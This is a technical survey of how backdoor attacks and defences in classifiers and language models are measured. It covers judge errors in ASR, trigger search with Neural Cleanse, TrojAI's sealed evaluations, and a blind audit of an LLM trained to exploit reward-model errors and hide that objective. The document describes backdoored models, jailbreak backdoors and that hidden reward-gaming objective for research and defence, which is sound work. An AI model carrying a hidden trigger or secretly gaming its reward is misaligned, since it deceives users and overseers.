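A language model can miss the target by chance, even on a prompt where the backdoor usually works. If the target sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 99 percent, it will produce the exact sentence 82 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, that falls to 12 percent. Real models tend to do better, because once they have begun a memorised sentence, the rest is almost certain. A looser rule than exact matching would also count many near misses as successes.

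The temperature setting changes these probabilities. The model gives every possible next token a score s, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T). If one token is 1,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 10 times as likely at temperature 3. Since there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, the unlikely ones together may then be more probable than the top-scoring one, and the text is likely to become incoherent.

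This matters for one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, which only changes the temperature. For the refusal backdoors, they found that 3.0 worked best, lowering the average ASR on Llama-2-7B from 84.1 to 18.1 percent. But a keyword rule can't distinguish a model whose backdoor has been removed from one that no longer writes sentences. They report perplexity as a check on quality, but for all five attacks the figure is identical with and without the defence, so it can't describe the text that the model produced at temperature 3.0.

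The paper's results for jailbreak backdoors have a different problem. The table of defences gives an average ASR of 96.1 percent without a defence, but its no-defence figures are the same as those from a sentiment classification test. The paper's main results give an average of 84.2 percent for jailbreaks. Compared with that average, five of the six defences changed the ASR by less than 2 points. The sixth, CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes, lowered the ASR much more but still left it at 42.2 percent.

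Safety training can also weaken a backdoor, because it may teach the model the opposite of what the attacker taught it. Souly and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a jailbreak backdoor in a model without safety training, because such a model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. They used German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the ASR to below 30 percent. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero.

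This test favoured the defender because the training directly targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. Souly and colleagues also note that the earlier sleeper-agent backdoors survived ordinary safety training, particularly in larger models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. The ASR of a jailbreak backdoor therefore applies only to the stage of training at which it was measured, and the next stage may change it.

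### How judge errors shift the rate

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share a of the failed attacks and wrongly rejects a share b of the successful ones. If the true success rate is t, the measured rate is

m = t × (1 − b) + (1 − t) × a

The table shows 1,000 responses scored by a judge with a = 5 percent and b = 10 percent.

| True successes | Successes missed | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
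| 960 | 96 | 2 | 86.6% |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 47.5% |
| 20 | 2 | 49 | 6.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |

Missed successes lower the measured ASR of a strong backdoor by almost 10 points. False alarms matter far more for a repaired model, because they would make a perfect repair appear to leave an ASR of 5 percent. A reader could hardly tell that repair from one that left a true ASR of 2 percent.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them:

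t = (m − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With the measured rate of 6.7 percent, this gives the true rate of 2 percent. If the evaluator believed that a was 3 percent, she would get 4.3 percent, and if she believed it was 6.7 percent, she would get zero. When the true rate is near zero, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of a.

That estimate takes a fair amount of hand labelling. Mansurov and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, with human labels on 50 examples, and the two agreed on 49 (98 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the true agreement is about 89 to nearly 100 percent. Fifty labels are enough to show that a measured success rate of 85.5 percent is not really zero, but too few to show whether another student's rate of 3.0 percent was real.

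Overall agreement also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If half of the hand-labelled responses are successes, a judge that is right 95 percent of the time could wrongly mark 10 percent of the failures as successes and miss none, or miss 10 percent of the successes and raise no false alarms. On a repaired model with a true ASR of 2 percent, the first judge would give an ASR of 11.8 percent and the second 1.8 percent.

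Using the same judge with and without the trigger only partly corrects for the judge's errors. If its two error rates, a and b, are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, or 0.85 in the example. But triggered responses may well be stranger than ordinary ones after a repair, and the judge could make more errors on them. Correcting the measured difference would then require more labels.

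### A removal method scored in two ways

Whether a repair seems to work can depend on the rule for judging success. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method, BkdAttr, that traces a backdoor to particular attention heads, the components through which a language model draws on earlier words as it writes. The method measures how much each head contributes to the target output. A defender can then switch off the heads that contribute most, or combine their typical activity into a "backdoor vector" and subtract it inside the model.

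In 2026 a single researcher reproduced both repairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and published the results informally online. The trigger was "Current Year: 2024" and the target was a fixed two-sentence apology. The researcher first scored the repairs by exact matching, as the original study had, and got broadly similar results. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0, then sorted the same responses into four groups: good, strange (a proper answer with irrelevant material or small errors), wrong, and refused.

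With 32 attention heads switched off in Llama-2, the judge found that the model still refused about 99 percent of 256 triggered prompts that it had not seen in training. The fixed apology appeared in 65.2 percent of the responses, down from 99.6 percent before the repair, so counting only exact matches would suggest that about a third of the backdoor was gone. In 58 of the responses, the model had only changed the wording, for instance from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Adding those 58 to the 167 exact matches gives 88 percent, so nearly 30 more refusals must have been phrased in other ways.

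Switching off heads also damaged the models' answers to ordinary prompts. Qwen's answers got worse with only two heads off, and with more off it refused some harmless requests. The researcher found no number of heads to switch off that helped with triggered prompts without harming answers to ordinary ones.

To compare repairs by what users would get, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

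behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the repair ÷ expected share of good answers)

The expected share comes from the model's performance without the trigger. If the backdoor replaces half of the good answers with the exact apology, ordinary ASR and behavioural ASR are both 50 percent. If the apology is reworded, ordinary ASR falls to zero but behavioural ASR stays at 50 percent.

Subtracting the backdoor vector gave these results:

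| Model | Good answers after repair | Expected | Behavioural ASR | Removal by exact matching | Removal by behavioural ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.5% | 65.6% | 53.6% | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 75% | 28% |

The fall from 95 to 46 percent probably understates the problem. The vector can be subtracted at any layer of the model, and the best layer depends on the measure. For Llama-2, layer 20 scored best on exact matching, but 69.5 percent of its responses were the same slightly shortened apology. Layer 11 scored best on good answers, with about ten times as many as layer 20, and the 46 percent comes from layer 11. A defender who relied on exact matching would have chosen layer 20, where the tenfold difference implies a removal rate of roughly 5 percent.

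Behavioural ASR also has a weakness, because it counts every bad answer against the repair, whatever caused it. Some of Llama-2's bad answers were strange or wrong rather than refusals, and subtracting the vector may have caused those by damaging the model. Its ASR of 53.6 percent therefore doesn't mean that the backdoor still acts on that share of prompts. Reporting the shares of refusals and good answers separately is more informative.

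The researcher checked the judge by labelling 280 responses by hand, and disagreed with it on 24. After reading the judge's reasons, the researcher attributed 13 of the disagreements to errors by the judge and 11 to errors in the hand labels, which gives an accuracy of 95.4 percent for the judge and 96.1 percent for the human. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the same person labelled the responses and settled the disagreements, and any mistake that the judge and the researcher both made would have gone unnoticed. Even an error rate of 10 percent would be too small to explain the difference between 65 and 99 percent.

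The experiment covers two small models and one type of backdoor, a fixed refusal. Exact matching is most likely to fail on this type because there are so many ways to refuse. The experiment doesn't show that published removal rates are generally twice as high as they should be. However, Mansurov and colleagues found the same failure of exact matching in other models and with other triggers, so it isn't limited to this repair or to one researcher's judge.

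## How ground truth is set and sealed

Evaluators make the models themselves and plant a backdoor in only some of them, so they know the right answer for each model before any defender sees it. They can't label a model just by looking at it, as they could a photograph of a truck, because nobody can see a backdoor by looking at a network's weights.

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes software that does this in bulk. It uses separate tables for the training data, the clean test data and the triggered test data. Each row lists one example's file, its true label, the label used in training and whether it contains the trigger. For a poisoned truck in the bird example, the row would read "truck, bird, yes".

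This record lists what the evaluator did to the data, but the evaluator still has to check whether the model learned the rule. Karra and colleagues count a backdoor as successful if the model still performs normally without the trigger and the attack reaches a success rate the attacker chooses. Their software tests the model on the clean data, on the triggered data, and on clean images from the classes that received the trigger in training. The third test matters when a trigger should redirect only one class. If accuracy on clean truck images fell from 93 to 63 percent, overall accuracy on ten equal classes would fall by only 3 points, and the evaluator might not notice.

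### Five questions with different answers

With the record and the finished model, an evaluator can answer five questions, and different defences face different ones.

| Question | Answer for the bird model | Defences scored on it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model backdoored? | Yes | Detectors that inspect a whole model |
| What is the target? | "Bird" | Detectors that also name a suspect class |
| What is the trigger? | A black-and-white 3×3 patch in the corner | Methods that reconstruct the trigger |
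| Does this input carry the trigger? | Yes for the 9,000 patched test images | Filters for training data or incoming inputs |
| Did the attack succeed on this input? | Yes for 8,730 of them | Repairs, by means of the ASR |

Abad and colleagues sort defences into three tasks: finding malicious samples (the fourth question), detecting a backdoor in a model (the first) and removing it (the fifth). The second and third questions come up less often, mainly for methods that search for an input change that pushes the model towards one class.

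A detector can get full credit for detecting a backdoored model even if it identifies the wrong target and trigger. For example, it might flag the bird model because it found a pattern that pushes images towards "cat".

The last two questions are also easy to confuse. If a filter stops the 8,730 images that the patch redirected and lets the other 270 through, it catches 97 percent of triggered inputs but 100 percent of successful attacks. A user would care more about the second figure, because the 270 images failed as attacks.

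For training data, the evaluator must decide whether "poisoned" means patched or mislabelled. If the attacker patches 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and labels them all "bird", about 100 will already show birds, so their labels remain correct. A filter that looks for mislabelled images would not be expected to flag these 100, so it can find at most about 90 percent of the patched images, even if it finds every mislabelled one. The table that Karra and colleagues describe supports either count, because it lists the true and assigned labels as well as the trigger.

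Sometimes a trigger appears without anyone placing it. In one TrojAI test, a game-playing agent had to get across a grid while avoiding squares of lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. The program scattered the lava at random, so a cross could form by chance. The evaluators changed the agent's reward whenever it saw the cross, so an accidental cross was as much a trigger as a deliberate one. To label such inputs correctly, an evaluator has to check every scene for the pattern instead of relying on a list of the scenes she altered.

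### How TrojAI built its answers

The TrojAI evaluators produced 19,264 models for the programme's tests, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged in size from malware classifiers with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The programme assumed a customer who has received a finished model from an outside developer and must decide whether to trust it. The main question was therefore the first of the five, and a detector had to give only the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

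Reese and colleagues define a backdoor by what the network does when the trigger is present. They point out that if a network consistently gets one kind of input wrong, a detector may not be able to tell a backdoor from poor training. An adversarial attack on a clean model can also look much like a backdoor. The evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could and reasonably robust against such attacks. False positives remained a major problem, and the teams had to write filters to remove them.

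In the early rounds, a typical input was a traffic sign in front of a street scene, and the trigger was a coloured polygon. Some triggers worked on every class, while others needed a particular source class, position or colour, and a single model could contain up to four triggers. The record for these models has to include every condition. An evaluator who had noted only "polygon" would test the trigger on the wrong signs or in the wrong colour, measure a low ASR, and perhaps conclude that the backdoor had failed.

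The evaluators also had to make sure that an attacker could use the trigger in practice. Some of their malware detectors took a list of 135 statistics about a PDF file, such as its page count, and the trigger was a set of chosen values for some of those statistics. Software can write any values into such a list, including ones that no PDF could have, so the evaluators kept only the altered lists they could turn back into a valid document.

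The first triggers in language models were fixed phrases that produced fixed responses, which made them easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would supply the other two words, because the phrase had appeared so often in the training that created the backdoor. The evaluators then switched to targets that change the meaning of the answer, such as the advertisements described earlier.

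Finally, each model had to meet minimum scores to qualify. In a 2023 round on answering questions about a text, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. F1 measures how well the model's answer overlaps with the expected one, which for triggered questions is the attacker's. In an April 2024 round with larger language models, a backdoored model needed an ASR above 95 percent for each of its triggers and a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

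Another 28,235 models were left over, more than the programme used. One round on film and product reviews had 2,664 models in the test and 15,464 left over. Some leftovers had missed the accuracy requirements and others were surplus, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

### Keeping the answers from the teams

The evaluators usually divided each round's models into three sets. They published the training set, which teams used to build and try out their detectors. The test set stayed sealed on machines run by NIST, the American standards agency, and determined the official results. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours and see its score each time, so they could gradually tune their detectors to the test set. The evaluators also kept a holdout set sealed, which let them check for this tuning.

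| Round | Models published | Models in the sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

The TrojAI evaluators deliberately published fewer models as the programme went on, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. A team with 1,000 labelled models can train a classifier to recognise the evaluators' backdoors, but a team with two needs a method that already works and can use the two models only to adjust its settings. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrojAI also supplied benign example images and statistics about each model's training data.

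To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it depends on, and shared it through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes and copied each container to a virtual machine, where it ran on the sealed models. The virtual machine had no network connection, so the detector couldn't look anything up or send anything out. The system then calculated the scores, updated a public leaderboard and sent the logs only to that team. A separate machine with a few published models let teams check whether their software ran.

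Reese and colleagues kept the test models from the teams so that nobody could examine them by hand, because the programme was meant to produce automatic tools. A person who reads a few hundred outputs might recognise an odd response that the detector had missed, and the score would then reflect the researcher's persistence as well as the method. Sending the teams the models and asking for answers would still have been much simpler. Research code is often written on the assumption that its author will be there to restart it, and a container that crashed on the sealed machine could take many hours to fix.

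### From a probability to a score

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability p that a model is backdoored, its penalty is −ln p when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 2.3 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99 and infinite at p = 1.

Suppose a test has 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. Detector A gives 0.6 to every backdoored model and 0.4 to every clean one. Detector B gives each model either 0.99 or 0.01 and is wrong about ten of them, five clean and five backdoored.

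| Detector | Wrong verdicts | Average cross-entropy (lower is better) | ROC-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| B, limited to 0.9 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

Detector B has the better cross-entropy score despite its ten mistakes, and it can improve that score considerably just by reporting less confident probabilities. The teams soon learned to do this and spent significant time adjusting their probabilities.

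The programme later made ROC-AUC its main metric. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC ignores how large the scores are, which is also its weakness. A detector that gives 0.02 to every clean model and 0.03 to every backdoored one has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a customer who tests one downloaded model and gets 0.025 learns nothing without a threshold. Backdoors are also probably much rarer outside the test, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. If a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones, nine in ten of its alarms are right when half of the models are backdoored. When one model in 1,000 is backdoored, fewer than one alarm in 100 is right.

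For repairs, the evaluators handed over a model, sometimes with a little data, and got back a changed one. They then tested it on clean and triggered inputs they had kept. The main score was fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

For language models, MMLU scores replaced accuracy. The good repair of the bird model mentioned earlier (ASR from 97 to 4 percent, clean accuracy from 93 to 91 percent) has a fidelity of 0.94. The useless model that labels everything "ship" has a fidelity of 0.11 but a defence effectiveness rate of 0.57. Fidelity gives a ruined model a much lower score because it multiplies its two parts.

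Fidelity doesn't work for clean models, because their ASR before the repair is close to zero and the formula divides by it, so the leaderboard separately reported how much accuracy the clean models kept. The formula also measures repairs against an ASR of zero. A perfect repair of the Bible-style backdoor would still leave an ASR of about 80 percent, so its fidelity would be only about 0.16.

### A blind audit by people

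Other evaluators have tested human judgement, which TrojAI kept out of its tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a group led from Anthropic, planted an objective in a language model and asked people to find it. As with a backdoor, the evaluators had to plant the objective, check that the model had learned it and keep it secret, but the objective had no trigger.

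The researchers first taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. To check the result, they tested behaviours they had never rewarded, and the model showed those too if it believed that reward models scored them highly. It had apparently learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

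Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and picking out meaningful features inside the network. The fourth team could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data. That probably explains its failure, but with only one such team, skill or luck could also be the reason.

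Scoring an audit like this takes more judgement than scoring a TrojAI detector, because the teams answer in words and the evaluator must decide how close an explanation has to be to count as correct. A team might correctly describe several of the odd behaviours but miss the objective behind them. In terms of the five questions, it would have shown that something was wrong with the model but not what.

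A game with one altered model also can't measure false alarms. Teams have good reason to expect a hidden objective, and a team that always reports one would never be wrong that it exists. An evaluator could fix this by adding unaltered models and not telling the teams which are which. She would need quite a few, since a team that raised no false alarms on ten unaltered models might still have a false-alarm rate of 25 percent.

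### When the planted attack barely works

Suppose an evaluator trains 100 models on poisoned data, and in 20 of them the patch redirects only 15 percent of the test images. She can label these 20 "backdoored", label them "clean" or throw them out.

Which label suits the 20 depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to find out whether somebody tampered with the model, they are positives. If it is meant to find models that an attacker can control, it is doubtful that they should count as positives. The choice also favours some detectors over others. A method that looks for unusual weights may detect traces of poisoning whether or not the attack works, and would lose points if the 20 counted as clean. A method that searches for a working trigger may find nothing, and would lose points if they counted as backdoored.

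Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models in each detection test and counted how many the detectors identified. On MNIST, two of the attacks had a low ASR, so the researchers considered a low detection rate reasonable. That is fair if a detector is meant to find working backdoors. But if such models stay in the count, the detection rate combines missed working backdoors with missed backdoors that seldom work, and readers need the ASR to tell them apart.

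Wang, Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding failed attacks. They study object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The attacks disrupt the whole scene at once. They measure performance by mAP, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places. They kept a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. The final pool had 288 models, 18 for each combination of attack type (or no attack), dataset and architecture.

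This rule ensures that the positives are dangerous, but it is very strict. A trigger that made an object detector miss half the pedestrians in a street would probably leave the mAP well above 0.05, so the model would be excluded. The 97 percent detection accuracy the paper reports for its own method therefore applies to backdoors that almost completely blind or confuse the object detector.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) had a good reason to keep weaker attacks in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service, as an ordinary customer would, to find out whether the service plants backdoors. The trigger is a whole category of unrelated images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier labels pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The authority trains its own clean and poisoned models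 and checks whether the delivered model behaves like the clean ones.

Ordinary backdoors of this kind worked about as often as the models classified clean images correctly. The researchers then had the dishonest service hide the backdoor by training the poisoned model to imitate a clean model's outputs on ordinary images. One setting controlled how much weight the imitation got. More weight hid the backdoor better but made it succeed less often, so requiring a minimum ASR would exclude many of the models that were hardest to recognise.

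For these hidden backdoors, Berta and colleagues included only models with an ASR of at least 25 percent in their main comparison, then repeated the comparison with no minimum and with a minimum of 50 percent. One of their methods generates images that the suspect model assigns to a class they don't look like. When the backdoor was most hidden, this method did best in all three comparisons. More papers could check in this way whether their conclusions depend on the cut-off, since it requires no new training. At least two poisoned models must remain at each cut-off for the evaluation to be possible.

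An earlier competition, which Reese and colleagues describe, kept even weaker backdoors. The organisers planted 16 in a single image classifier and asked competitors to reconstruct the triggers. Eight of the triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork or a chair, and had success rates between 17.6 and 42.8 percent.

| Test | What a planted backdoor had to achieve |
|---|---|
| TrojAI, question answering, 2023 | F1 above 0.75 on triggered questions |
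| TrojAI, language models, April 2024 | ASR above 95% for every trigger |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | mAP below 0.05 on triggered images |
| Berta and colleagues, hidden backdoors | ASR of at least 25% |
| Competition with 16 backdoors | No apparent minimum; the weakest had an ASR of 17.6% |

Under TrojAI's 95 percent rule, 11 of the competition's 16 backdoors would not have qualified.

### How much easier the test becomes

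Discarding weak attacks raises a detector's score if they are harder to detect. In the example of 100 poisoned models, suppose a detector finds 95 percent of the 80 strong backdoors and 40 percent of the 20 weak ones. Its detection rate is 84 percent across all 100, but dropping the weak ones would raise the reported rate to 95 percent.

Reese and colleagues give two reasons to worry about this. An attack with a low ASR needs fewer poisoned examples, so it may leave fewer traces. It can also be enough for the attacker if the trigger appears many times or the model has many users. The models that evaluators discard may thus resemble the ones a careful attacker would choose to make.

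The programme could test whether its inclusion rule made detection easier, because it had kept the models the rule excluded. For the question-answering round, the evaluators collected models that were good at the task but had failed the requirement for triggered questions. Most had an F1 score between 0.1 and 0.4 on those questions, and none exceeded 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024 on these models and the original clean ones. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the rule had made the test hardly any easier in this round.

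In the April 2024 round, the evaluators found 12 leftover models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95 percent. Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the official test, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

Chance could account for part of this, since there were only 12 weak models and the official test had only 12 models. The perfect scores are less likely to be luck. If half of the official test models were backdoored, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly. But a perfect score on a 12-model test with very strong backdoors is little evidence of how well a detector would find weaker ones.

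Leftover models are also an imperfect substitute for models a careful attacker would make. The evaluators tried to plant strong backdoors in them and failed, whereas an attacker who wants a weak backdoor might use fewer poisoned examples from the start. The result could be harder or easier to detect than a failed strong backdoor.

A low ASR doesn't always mean a well-hidden backdoor, either. In the competition with 16 backdoors, survey participants tried to identify each trigger from the competitors' reconstructions, choosing from eight options. With one method's reconstructions, 85 percent recognised the fork, which had an ASR of 30.8 percent, while only 5 percent recognised the elephant skin texture, which had an ASR of 100 percent.

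Another TrojAI experiment suggests that ASR can be a proxy for another property of a backdoor, in this case where the target response appears. The evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its backdoor was active. Across all the backdoors, probe accuracy rose with ASR, with a correlation of about 0.8, but much of this came from where the models were trained to place the response. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the response always came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The correlation with ASR fell to 0.48 within the first group and was slightly negative within the second. A minimum ASR would probably have removed more backdoors from the second group, making the test easier mainly because of where the response appeared.

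An evaluator can keep weak attacks in the test by planting backdoors over a range of success rates and reporting the detection rate for each part of the range. Adding harder cases can greatly reduce measured detection performance. For robust models trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, Berta and colleagues compared models by their outputs on ordinary test images. With ordinary backdoors, this separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. When they mixed in the hidden backdoors and used a larger reference collection, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by only 48 percentage points. Their method with generated images did better, at 72 points.

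### What to call a weakness that nobody planted

A model without a planted backdoor may still have a natural trojan. A detector that finds one loses points because the evaluator's record lists the model as clean, even though the warning might be useful to a buyer.

Evaluators have mostly tried to keep such cases out of their tests. This was part of the purpose of TrojAI's robust training. When Berta and colleagues chose unrelated images to use as a trigger, they excluded the category that most strongly activated the attacked class in a clean model. They describe this category as the closest to a natural backdoor. Both decisions make the labels more reliable, but a customer's model has not gone through the same selection.

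Poisoned models can have unplanned weaknesses. Berta and colleagues found that such models often assigned unrelated images to a poisoned class, including kinds of images that were never in the poisoned data. If the record lists "fruit and vegetables" as the trigger and a defender reports that pictures of furniture also work, she may be right about the model even though her answer doesn't match the record.

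The same paper describes a service that plants no backdoor but saves money by training for less time than it promised. The authority's method might well flag the resulting model. That would be a false positive according to the record, but the researchers argue that flagging it is not necessarily a flaw, since the customer has been cheated anyway.

The simplest solution is to give each model two labels, one for whether anybody planted a backdoor and one for whether an attacker can exploit the model. A model with an unplanted weakness would be labeled "no" and "yes", and a model on which the attack failed would be labeled "yes" and perhaps "no". The evaluator can fill in the first label from her record, but she has to search for weaknesses to fill in the second, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there are none.

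### Models found in the world

Even the first label is only as reliable as the evaluator's control over the model's history. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, but this was often too expensive for object detectors and language models, so the evaluators started from models that others had published. "Clean" then meant that the evaluators had added no backdoor, because they had no complete record of what had happened to the model before. Training from scratch removes this doubt, but the data could still contain a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues point out that nobody can check every example in a collection taken from the internet.

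A company that downloads a model has no record of whether anyone planted a backdoor in it. Even an honest developer may not know what was in the training data. Calling the model "clean" can therefore mean only that nobody is known to have planted anything. A later discovery could overturn that label, but even a working trigger would not prove that somebody planted it on purpose.

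## Detecting a backdoor when the target is unknown

A company that downloads an image classifier has no record of a trigger or a target, but it knows which labels the classifier can output. If these are the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the backdoor has a single target, the target must be one of the ten, so the defender can check each class in turn. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced a detection method based on this idea, and researchers still use it as a baseline. The method requires the model, correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power for a long search.

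### Searching for the smallest change

A defender would have to alter a large part of most photographs to get a clean classifier to label them all "bird", but a 3×3 patch is enough on the model with the bird backdoor. The smallest change that sends nearly every image to the target class should therefore be about as small as the trigger, while the other nine classes should need much bigger changes.

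The search describes a change by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The altered image x′ has, at pixel i,

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) × xᵢ + mᵢ × Δᵢ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. For each label y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

over the clean images. Here ℓ is the classifier's error if y were the right answer, so it is small when the model confidently labels the altered images y. The size of the change, |m|, is the sum of the mask values. The weight λ sets how much size matters, and the search adjusts it as it goes so that more than 99 percent of the images still get the label y. Pixel values vary continuously, so the computer can calculate which small adjustments would help and make them all at once, which is far quicker than trying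 patches one by one.

The defender now has one size for each label and has to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD: take the median size, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. Then

anomaly index = |size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median.

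Suppose the search gives these ten sizes for the bird model.

| Class | Size of smallest change | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 46 | 0.5 |
| Car | 58 | 0.7 |
| Bird | 12 | 3.8 |
| Cat | 41 | 1.0 |
| Deer | 50 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 44 | 0.7 |
| Frog | 52 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 61 | 1.0 |
| Ship | 55 | 0.4 |
| Truck | 63 | 1.2 |

The median is 51 and the MAD is 7, so the denominator is 10.4 and the method flags any class below about 30, which is only "bird". With the mean and standard deviation instead, "bird" would score only 2.5, because its own small value lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

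Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had backdoored four of the models themselves, using a white square covering about 1 percent of the image as the trigger. These four recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The other two were face-recognition models that another research group had backdoored by a different method. All six backdoored models had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2.

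A cut-off of 2 can flag many labels that have no backdoor. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, each of these labels would have a 2.3 percent chance of being flagged as unusually small, so about one clean ten-class model in five would raise a false alarm. A face-recognition model with 1,283 people would have about 29 false flags. The backdoored face-recognition model had 23 besides the correct one, but its clean counterpart had none, so the sizes can't have followed a normal distribution in both. Wang, Yao and colleagues don't regard the false flags as a problem, because those labels were easier to attack than the rest and a user might want to know that.

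### A success rate of the defender's own

Each search ends with a candidate trigger, and the defender can measure how often it works. The six candidates for the true targets had success rates above 97.5 percent, and the planted triggers had rates above 97.0 percent, but only the planted triggers' rates are the evaluator's ASR. The candidates' rates are high because the search enlarges the change until almost every image gets the chosen label. The search does the same for "truck" and "frog", so only the size of the change is evidence of a backdoor, even when the success rate is 99 percent.

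The candidate may also differ considerably from the attacker's trigger.

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, other group's square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, other group's watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the candidate appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it, but in the last two it appeared elsewhere and looked different. The search penalises size, so it drops any part of the trigger that the model doesn't need. The model also may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour.

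The difference matters when a defender uses her candidate to check a repair. On the model with the other group's square, Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off the 30 percent of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the candidate. The candidate's success rate fell to 10.1 percent, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3 percent of images. A defender without the record could have measured only the 10.1 percent and would have thought the repair nearly complete. Retraining the model instead on correctly labeled images that carried the candidate cut the planted trigger's success rate from 99.9 to 3.7 percent.

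A small candidate can also appear for a class that has no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse can construct a trigger with near-perfect success for such a class. On CIFAR-10, one of these triggers looked like an aeroplane, so the model labelled the altered images "aeroplane". If the search on a clean model found a change of size 25 for "aeroplane" and changes of between 41 and 63 for the other nine classes, "aeroplane" could easily have an index of 2.5, and the method would flag it.

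The remedy in *Pick your Poison* resembles the attack success rate difference, except that the defender doesn't need a clean model. She repairs the suspect model, then searches for a change to the input that makes the original model give the target label but leaves the repaired model's answers correct. A planted trigger should meet both conditions, whereas a picture of an aeroplane should fail the second because it would mislead the repaired model too. This works only if the repair weakened the backdoor, which the defender can't verify directly.

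### Where a list of labels stops helping

The outlier test assumes that most labels have no backdoor. Suppose an attacker also gives "cat", "dog" and "aeroplane" their own triggers, so that four of the ten classes need changes of size 10 to 13. The median stays at 51, the MAD rises to 11, and the test still flags all four. If "deer" also gets a trigger, the median drops to 32.5 and the MAD rises to 22. No class below the median then has an index near 2, so the test flags none of the five backdoors.

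In real models, Wang, Yao and colleagues could detect up to 3 infected labels of 10 for digits, 8 of 43 for traffic signs, 24 of 65 for one face dataset and 375 of 1,283 for the other. Beyond the limit for traffic signs, the search for each label still produced candidates that looked like the planted triggers, so a person who inspected them could have noticed what the statistical test missed.

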